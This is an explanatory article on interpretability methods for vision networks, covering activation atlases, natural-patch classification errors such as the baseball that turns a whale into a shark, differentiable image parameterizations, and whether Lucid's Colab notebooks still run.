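Many cells in the figures are also labeled with a class. The code computes each sampled vector's attributions to all 1,000 logits, using the formula from Building Blocks. It then averages these attributions over each cell and labels the cell with the class that has the highest average. Averaging matters because the gradient depends on the rest of the photograph, so the same patch of fur may support one class in one picture and a different class in another.

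A label names the class that the cell supports most, which may not be what the icon depicts. In mixed4c, cells that show only water have labels such as "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus". ImageNet has very few classes for people, so cells that show people have labels such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie". In the lower layers, the attributions are tiny and the labels are almost arbitrary. Mixed5b, the last layer before the logits, has a linear relationship to them, so attribution there needs no approximation.

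### What the maps showed

In the atlas of mixed4c, animal heads fill the top left. Fur and the backs of four-legged animals are below them, followed by legs and feet on various kinds of ground, then bare ground, which gradually turns into beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have their own regions, and the fruit is mostly sorted by colour. The people have strikingly uniform skin colour, which Carter and colleagues suspected came from the training photographs. Carter and colleagues also traced paths across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, but cautioned that they had drawn these paths on the finished projection and did not know what the paths looked like in the original space.

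Comparing layers shows how the features develop. The cells that support "cabbage" contain vague textures in mixed3b, generic leaves in mixed4c, and leaves curled into a ball in mixed5b. Sand and water appear separately in mixed4c, where both strongly support the class "sandbar", but a single icon combines them in mixed5b. Carter and colleagues interpreted this as a new concept formed from two old ones. That may be right, but each position in mixed5b also covers more of the photograph, so sand and water more often fall within the same view. Averaging sand and water vectors in one cell could also produce a mixed icon.

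Each layer's atlas has its own layout, and similar features land in unrelated places, so a reader has to find the sand in both layers' maps by eye. Maps of two slightly different networks are just as hard to compare, which is partly why Carter and colleagues considered atlases inadequate for helping researchers improve their models. Broader comparisons are still possible when they don't require matching maps cell by cell. Six months later, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) used atlases in *Wider Networks Learn Better Features* to study networks of different widths. They found that single neurons in wide networks were not interpretable but that groups of neurons were.

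An atlas also hides how the network builds its activation vectors. Each vector is a mixture of a few hundred channels, but the atlas shows only the mixtures in the sample, not what they have in common, so it gives little help in thinking about combinations that the sample lacks.

### Atlases for one class

To study one class, a reader can fade out every cell that does not support it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, this leaves clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows support "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat", so the water has to help separate the two classes.

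To make a class activation atlas, Carter and colleagues removed vectors not relevant to the chosen class before making the map, using one of two filters. One filter keeps a vector only if the chosen class is the one it supports most, which works well for background features whose effect is weak but specific. The other keeps every vector that contributes strongly to the class, even if it contributes more to a different one. With this filter, the atlas for "snorkel" includes fish, because fish often appear in photographs of snorkellers. For these smaller maps, they generally got better results from t-SNE, an older projection method that also preserves neighbourhoods, and suspected this was because the data were sparser.

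Many of these atlases show what one would expect. In Google's announcement, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, 2019), the atlas for "red fox" shows pointed ears, white snouts and snowy or wooded backgrounds.

### The baseball and the shark

To compare two classes, Carter and colleagues placed each icon horizontally by the difference between its attributions to the two, and used t-SNE to group similar icons vertically. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", an icon on the shark's side unexpectedly looked like the red stitching of a baseball. In the mixed5b atlas for the shark, the same feature supported various kinds of ball, with "baseball" ranked first. The network apparently used one detector for both stitching and a shark's white teeth and pink mouth.

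Carter and colleagues tested a prediction of this reading by pasting a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The top class changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the ball, the top class changed to "baseball".

They also found that something like a steam locomotive distinguished "scuba diver" from "snorkel", probably because the same detector responds to air tanks, and that noodles distinguished "wok" from "frying pan". The noodles are a different kind of error, since they look nothing like a wok but probably appeared in woks more often than in frying pans in the training photographs. In VentureBeat's article *OpenAI and Google detail activation atlases, a technique for visualizing AI decision-making*, Carter said the researchers had not known about the noodles until the atlas revealed them.

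A single photograph is weak evidence, so Ludwig Schubert tested ten patches for the comparisons on 1,000 training images of the original class. They changed the classification to the intended class in about 2 in 5 images. Using the best of the four corners and the most effective size for each image raised the rate to about 1 in 2, though picking the best of several attempts would raise any success rate. Results varied widely between patches. OpenAI's *Introducing activation atlases* reports 45 percent for noodles and up to 93 percent for others.

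Schubert compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check that it did more than cover up part of the whale. The experiment supports the claim that people can read an atlas, predict an unexpected mistake and then produce it, but it does not show how often atlases reveal such mistakes. Carter and colleagues acknowledged that many comparisons reveal none, that some icons have no effect when pasted in, and that they had tested only one model. They also noted that adversarial patches, which an algorithm optimizes to fool a classifier, work far more reliably, and they expected that some other method would find natural patches more systematically.

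*Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) describes a program that first creates artificial patches that cause a chosen mistake. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the ones that produce the most similar activations, and tests the best candidates. Without a person interpreting anything, the program found working patches for all nine mistakes of this kind that the researchers knew from earlier work on ImageNet, including the three from *Activation Atlas*.

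Across 5,000 pairs of easily confused classes, 6.9 percent of the program's patches succeeded on at least half of the images, compared with 10.4 percent of their control patches, which were cut from the middle of photographs of the target class. Random noise is therefore a weak baseline, since an ordinary piece of the target can work better than a surprising object. The baseball is still interesting because it isn't part of a shark. Between unrelated classes, such as clothing and traffic, only one natural patch in 1,000 succeeded on at least half of the images. The pairs in *Activation Atlas* are all closely related, which probably made them easier to confuse.

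### Whether experts read an atlas the same way

Carter and colleagues described the regions of their maps themselves and did not test whether other people would see the same things. Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on a different kind of network in *Class visualizations and activation atlases for computational pathology*. They made atlases of UNI, a vision transformer for microscope images of tissue, and asked four pathologists to label each atlas cell independently. Their pipeline follows the original, except that it uses t-SNE instead of UMAP and takes one vector for each whole image patch. For each icon, the optimizer minimizes the distance to the average vector, so it has to match the vector's length as well as its direction.

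The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For nine types of colorectal tissue, the pathologists' kappa was 0.58 on the atlas cells, compared with 0.75 on real scans, so they often, but not always, agreed on which tissue an icon showed. Labels from average attribution agreed with the pathologists about as well as the pathologists agreed with one another, which is some support for how Carter and colleagues labelled their cells.

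Agreement depended heavily on how fine the categories were. The study's preprint, *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Learning-Based Computational Pathology* (2026), gives a kappa of 0.82 for an atlas of five cancers when colon and rectal cancers count as one category, 0.59 when they count as two, and 0.11 for eleven separate cancers. The preprint attributes the overlap in the atlases to real similarity between the diseases rather than to the visualization. The journal version more cautiously describes overlap and similarity as varying together, and warns against treating closeness or cluster borders on the map as measurements of the original activation space.

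## Differentiable Image Parameterizations and the Colab notebooks

Activation grids and activation atlases came mainly from new objectives. Alexander Mordvintsev, Nicola Pezzotti, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah published *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* on 25 July 2018, between the Building Blocks and Activation Atlas articles. It is about the parameterization instead. An optimizer can adjust numbers other than pixel values, as long as a differentiable rule turns them into an image, so that backpropagation can work out how each number affects the objective.

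Mordvintsev and his co-authors gave four reasons why the choice of parameterization matters. Two of them, easier optimization and different basins of attraction, apply to Lucid's Fourier parameterization. The other two are that a parameterization can limit which images are possible, and that it can produce the image from another object, such as a 3D model, so that the optimizer in effect works on that object.

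The article presents six techniques, each with its own notebook.

| Technique | What the optimizer adjusts | How it becomes an image |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned interpolation | Fourier coefficients for each frame, plus coarse grids shared by all frames | Sum of the two, then a sigmoid |
| Style transfer | Fourier coefficients | Inverse Fourier transform |
| CPPN | Weights of a small neural network | The network computes a colour for each position |
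| Semi-transparent images | Colour and opacity | Blending with a random background |
| 3D textures | Fourier coefficients of a texture | Rendering of a 3D model from a random angle |
| 3D style transfer | Fourier coefficients of a texture | The same rendering |

Unlike the other examples, flat style transfer uses Lucid's default parameterization. This was new only compared with other style transfer code, which usually optimized pixels directly.

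### Style transfer, CPPNs and 3D textures

Style transfer adjusts an image until its activations match those of a content image at each position and the Gram matrices of its activations match those of a style image. Almost everyone used versions of the VGG network for this, because other networks gave poor results. Proposed explanations were that VGG keeps information that other networks discard and that newer networks shrink their grids too aggressively. Mordvintsev and his co-authors suspected that checkerboard patterns in the gradient also played a part. With the Fourier parameterization, they got good results from InceptionV1.

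Lucid's style transfer notebook repaints a photograph of Big Ben in the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. It then repeats the run with a plain pixel parameterization, once with the default transformations and once without. Both pixel versions look worse, and an enlarged detail of the second shows checkerboard patterns. The first two runs differ only in parameterization, so the comparison is fair, though it covers only one network and one pair of images. The comparison doesn't rule out the other two explanations, since VGG may have several advantages.

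A compositional pattern producing network, or CPPN, takes a position (*x*, *y*) and returns a colour. Running it at every point of a grid draws a picture. The one in Lucid's CPPN notebook has eight layers of 24 channels and 8,451 parameters, whereas a Fourier image 224 pixels square has 151,872. The small network can represent little pixel-level noise, which is probably why the notebook works without transformation robustness. The pictures look smooth and glowing, and the article compares them to light-painting. Because the network accepts any position, a reader can train it at 224 pixels and draw the picture at 800. Blending the weights of two trained networks gives an animation in which one picture turns into the other.

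For 3D models, the optimizer keeps the shape fixed and adjusts the texture, a flat image that a renderer wraps around a mesh of triangles. A UV map records which part of the texture belongs on which triangle. At every step, Mordvintsev and his co-authors rendered the model from a new random angle, ran the network on the rendering, and used the UV map to pass the gradient back to the texture. They did this because wrapping an ordinary optimized image around the mesh leaves visible seams, and the patterns vary in size and direction across the surface.

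For 3D style transfer, the code renders each view twice, with the original texture and with the new one, and compares the content of the two renders. Optimizing the style of each view separately pushed every element of the style into every view, so using *The Starry Night* produced stars everywhere. Comparing a running average of the Gram matrices over recent views gave more pleasing results. In Lucid's notebook, the average keeps 95 percent of its old value at each step. The authors also 3D-printed a bunny model textured this way.

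### Semi-transparent images

An ordinary feature visualization doesn't show which parts of the image matter. When the objective is a single neuron, some areas strongly affect its activation and others hardly affect it, but the optimizer fills in both. *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* gives each pixel an opacity $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that unimportant areas can become transparent.

InceptionV1 accepts only ordinary colour images, so the code blends the image $I$ with a background $B$ before running the network:

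$$O = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)B$$

The code draws a new random background at every step, because a transparent pixel over a constant black background would be the same as a black pixel. Making an area transparent then lowers the score unless the neuron responds well whatever background shows through. "Differentiable Image Parameterizations" uses smooth random noise for the background and reports that other kinds of noise and real photographs worked about as well.

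Left alone, the optimizer makes the whole image opaque, because this gives it full control over what the network receives. To prevent this, the authors multiplied the objective by the image's average transparency:

$$\text{obj}_{\text{new}} = \text{obj}_{\text{old}} \times (1 - \text{mean}(\alpha))$$

Suppose the activation is 1,000 and the mean opacity is 0.5, so the score is 1,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 500. Raising the opacity to 0.6 increases the score only if the activation rises above 1,250, because 1,250 × 0.4 is also 500. Raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 increases the score only if the activation more than doubles. The pressure towards transparency therefore grows as the image becomes more opaque.

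An additional Lucid notebook on backgrounds controls opacity differently. It penalizes each image by 10,000 times the squared difference between its mean opacity and 0.25, which pushes every image towards that mean. Its authors had expected a background optimized to oppose the channel to help narrow down which areas needed to be opaque. The optimized background worked no better than a random one, and seemed to make areas around the object opaque as well. They called this a null result and published the code mainly for people who wanted to experiment.

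### Aligned interpolation between two channels

To study how two channels interact, one can make a series of images in which the objective shifts gradually from one channel to the other. Lucid's interpolation notebook does this for channels 476 and 460 of mixed4a. It optimizes several frames in one batch to raise

$$J = \sum_i \left[(1-w_i)\,a_{476}(x_i) + w_i\,a_{460}(x_i)\right]$$

where $x_i$ is frame $i$, $a$ is a channel's average activation, and $w_i$ rises in equal steps from 0 in the first frame to 1 in the last. With five frames, the weights are 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.

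This already shows some interaction, such as ovals that start to appear in the second frame. But when the frames play as an animation, eyes and other landmarks jump from place to place, which hides the smaller effect of changing the weights. The landmarks jump because each image starts from different random noise. Even five images optimized for the same objective, channel 460 alone, have different layouts.

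Olah's solution was to share some of the parameters between frames:

$$P^i = \sigma\left(P^i_{\text{unique}} + P_{\text{shared}}\right)$$

Here $P^i$ is frame $i$, $P^i_{\text{unique}}$ is specific to that frame, $P_{\text{shared}}$ is common to all frames, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid. As with the shared images in activation grids, each frame can still become any image, but the optimizer is more likely to find solutions in which the frames are aligned.

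*Differentiable Image Parameterizations* explains this with a toy problem in which two variables, $x$ and $y$, each minimize

$$L(z) = (z^2-1)^2$$

This loss is zero at 1 and at −1. If the variables start at random and move independently, they end up with opposite signs half the time. Now let $x = u_x + s$ and $y = u_y + s$, where $s$ is shared. Gradient descent with step size $\eta$ moves $y$ by

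$$\Delta y = -\eta\,[\,2L'(y) + L'(x)\,], \qquad L'(z) = 4z(z^2-1)$$

so $x$ now affects where $y$ goes. Suppose $x$ starts at 0.5 and $y$ at −0.1. The slopes are −1.5 and about 0.4. On its own, $y$ would move down to −1. With the shared parameter, its first step is about $+0.7\eta$, and if the steps are small, both variables end up at 1. In an image, the equivalent of a shared sign is an eye in the same place in neighbouring frames.

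The notebook builds the shared part from small grids of colour values, smoothly enlarged to full size. It runs several versions with six frames. It doesn't print a score for the final combination, but Lucid's earlier notebook on neuron interactions, which contains the same code, does.

| Parameters | Objective at step 512 |
|---|---|
| One full-size image shared by all frames | 6,464 |
| One 8 × 8 grid shared by all frames | 363 |
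| Two 8 × 8 grids, blended from the first frame to the last | 449 |
| A Fourier image for each frame, plus six sets of shared grids | 7,414 |

One shared image gives perfect alignment but no interpolation, since all six frames are identical. The 8 × 8 grids are too blurry to activate either channel much. The last version combines the advantages of both. Four of its grids, with 64, 32, 16 and 8 cells per side, are the same in every frame. The other two sets, with 16 and 8 cells per side, each have one grid for the first frame and one for the last, and the frames in between gradually blend the two. Together, the grids contain 18,240 numbers, compared with 299,520 for the six Fourier images, but they include the coarse structure that determines the layout. The score is 15 percent higher than with one shared image, although that run used an older version of Lucid.

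The result was "still not perfectly aligned, but much better", and a yellow swirl in one corner gradually turned into an eye. The authors judged the alignment by looking at the frames and did not measure it. Parameters can also be shared too much, as when the authors tried sharing them in the notebook on transparent backgrounds and the images came out almost identical.

An optional last step rewards neighbouring frames for having similar activations in mixed3b and mixed4a. The published animation also uses this reward, but it changes the objective, so Lucid's notebook treats it as mostly an aesthetic experiment. In that run, the score fell from 7,277 at step 512 to 6,642 at step 1,024. The transformations differ at every step, so some of this drop may be due to chance.

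### What the notebooks reproduce

When Olah and Satyanarayan announced Lucid, they promised that the notebooks would make it easy to reproduce the visualizations in Building Blocks without any setup. For all four articles, the notebooks generally reproduce a technique and give an equivalent image, not the identical figure. The README of a later copy of Lucid groups the notebooks by article.

| Article | Subjects of the notebooks | Main differences from the figures |
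|---|---|---|
| Feature Visualization | Negative channels, diversity, neuron interactions, the optimization methods | Fewer steps, different random starts, no ImageNet photographs |
| Building Blocks | Semantic dictionaries, activation grids, spatial and channel attribution, neuron groups | Simpler interfaces, some ready-made images |
| Differentiable Image Parameterizations | The six techniques | New images made by the same methods |
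| Activation Atlas | Includes a small atlas | A smaller, fixed grid |

Most runs take the default 512 steps instead of the 2,560 used in *Feature Visualization*, and each starts from different random noise. Lucid's notebook on neuron interactions also visualizes random directions, which are random combinations of channels, and includes a warning that its images won't match those in the article. It leaves out the dataset photographs because of restrictions on ImageNet.

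Some notebooks also skip the computationally heavy steps. The semantic dictionaries notebook downloads ready-made spritemaps and shows only one layer at a time, without the article's links between layers and classes. The activation grid notebook makes every cell the same size instead of scaling cells by activation strength, as the article does.

The stated aim of *Simple Activation Atlas* is to reproduce the atlas article's results, but the notebook produces only a single image of a 20 × 20 grid. The atlas viewer on Distill offers grids from 20 × 20 to 320 × 320, along with zooming, class labels and a filter for positive or negative influence on a class.

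Lucid's 3D style transfer notebook comes closer to showing how the authors prepared a published figure. Its main example runs for 400 steps on one bunny model. A loop at the end applies eleven style images to each of four models, running 800 steps for each combination, and saves the results for a web page. The authors explained that they often left such code out of their notebooks because it was not very interesting. A reader can therefore check the methods in the notebooks, but usually can't rebuild an article's interactive diagrams from them.

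### Whether the notebooks still run

The original notebooks no longer run on Colab without changes because they depend on TensorFlow 1, and Lucid never officially supported TensorFlow 2. Lucid's tutorial uses a Colab command to select TensorFlow 1 and stops if it finds any other version. According to Google Colab's *Release notes*, Google finished removing Python 2 in March 2022 and withdrew TensorFlow 1 on 11 August 2022. By August 2025, Colab used Python 3.12 and TensorFlow 2.19.

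Choosing an older Colab environment doesn't help either. Google Colab's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that past versions remain available for only one year. In spring 2026, the oldest dated from July 2025 and had TensorFlow 2.18. Readers also can't simply install TensorFlow 1 on Colab, because its last releases work only with Python 3.7 or older.

Several notebooks install a specific old version of Lucid. The ones on semantic dictionaries, neuron groups and neuron interactions use 0.0.5, and the tutorial uses 0.2.3. This protects them from later changes to Lucid but not from changes to Python or TensorFlow. Most notebooks for *Differentiable Image Parameterizations* use the command `pip install -q lucid>=0.2.3`, which installs the newest release without requiring version 0.2.3 or later, because the shell treats the unquoted `>` as an instruction to write the output to a file.

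Moving to TensorFlow 2 would not be enough to repair every notebook, because some have further problems of their own.

| Problem | Notebook | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Python 2 `print` statements | Neuron groups, transparent backgrounds | Add parentheses |
| Adding `range` objects, which Python 3 does not allow | Tutorial | Convert them to lists first |
| `tensorflow.contrib`, which TensorFlow 2 lacks | CPPN | Rewrite the network's layers |
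| `ANTIALIAS`, a setting that the Pillow image library has removed | 3D style transfer | Use `LANCZOS` |

In Lucid's notebook on neuron groups, the main function contains a `print` statement that is a syntax error in Python 3, so the whole cell fails to run and the function is never defined. The notebook also needs an old version of Svelte to build its interface.

Nobody is likely to fix these problems in the original repository, which ecosyste.ms lists as archived, with 85 open issues and a last update on 6 February 2023. The most faithful way to rerun the notebooks is probably to install an old version of Python and TensorFlow 1 locally. Even then, the notebooks download images, spritemaps and 3D models from the web, so they will work only as long as those files stay online.

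### Lucent and other options

After Google withdrew TensorFlow 1 from Colab, someone made a modified copy of Lucid that supports TensorFlow 2. That copy is the closest replacement for a reader who wants to keep the original code.

Lim Swee Kiat's Lucent recreates much of Lucid in PyTorch. It is an independent project, and its README describes it as "pre-alpha". Lucent's *Notebook Library* contains a tutorial, a guide to using different models, and notebooks on diversity, neuron interactions, feature inversion (reconstructing an image from its activations), style transfer and activation grids. It has no notebooks for semantic dictionaries, neuron groups, 3D textures or activation atlases. Lucent's code does include modules for CPPNs and low-resolution grids, so a programmer could rebuild aligned interpolation from existing parts.

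Lucent's images may differ from the ones in Distill even when the method is the same. The introductory guide to Lucent loads a version of GoogLeNet from torchvision, PyTorch's image library, with weights from a different training run. The same channel number can refer to different features in different training runs, so channel 476 in this version may detect something else. Anyone who wants to see the channels from the articles has to load the weights that Lucid used.

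Researchers were still using the methods in 2026, for instance in the tissue atlases by Gustav, Wolf and colleagues. OpenAI Microscope, a website launched in 2020, let readers view a large collection of images made with these methods for several vision models, without running code.
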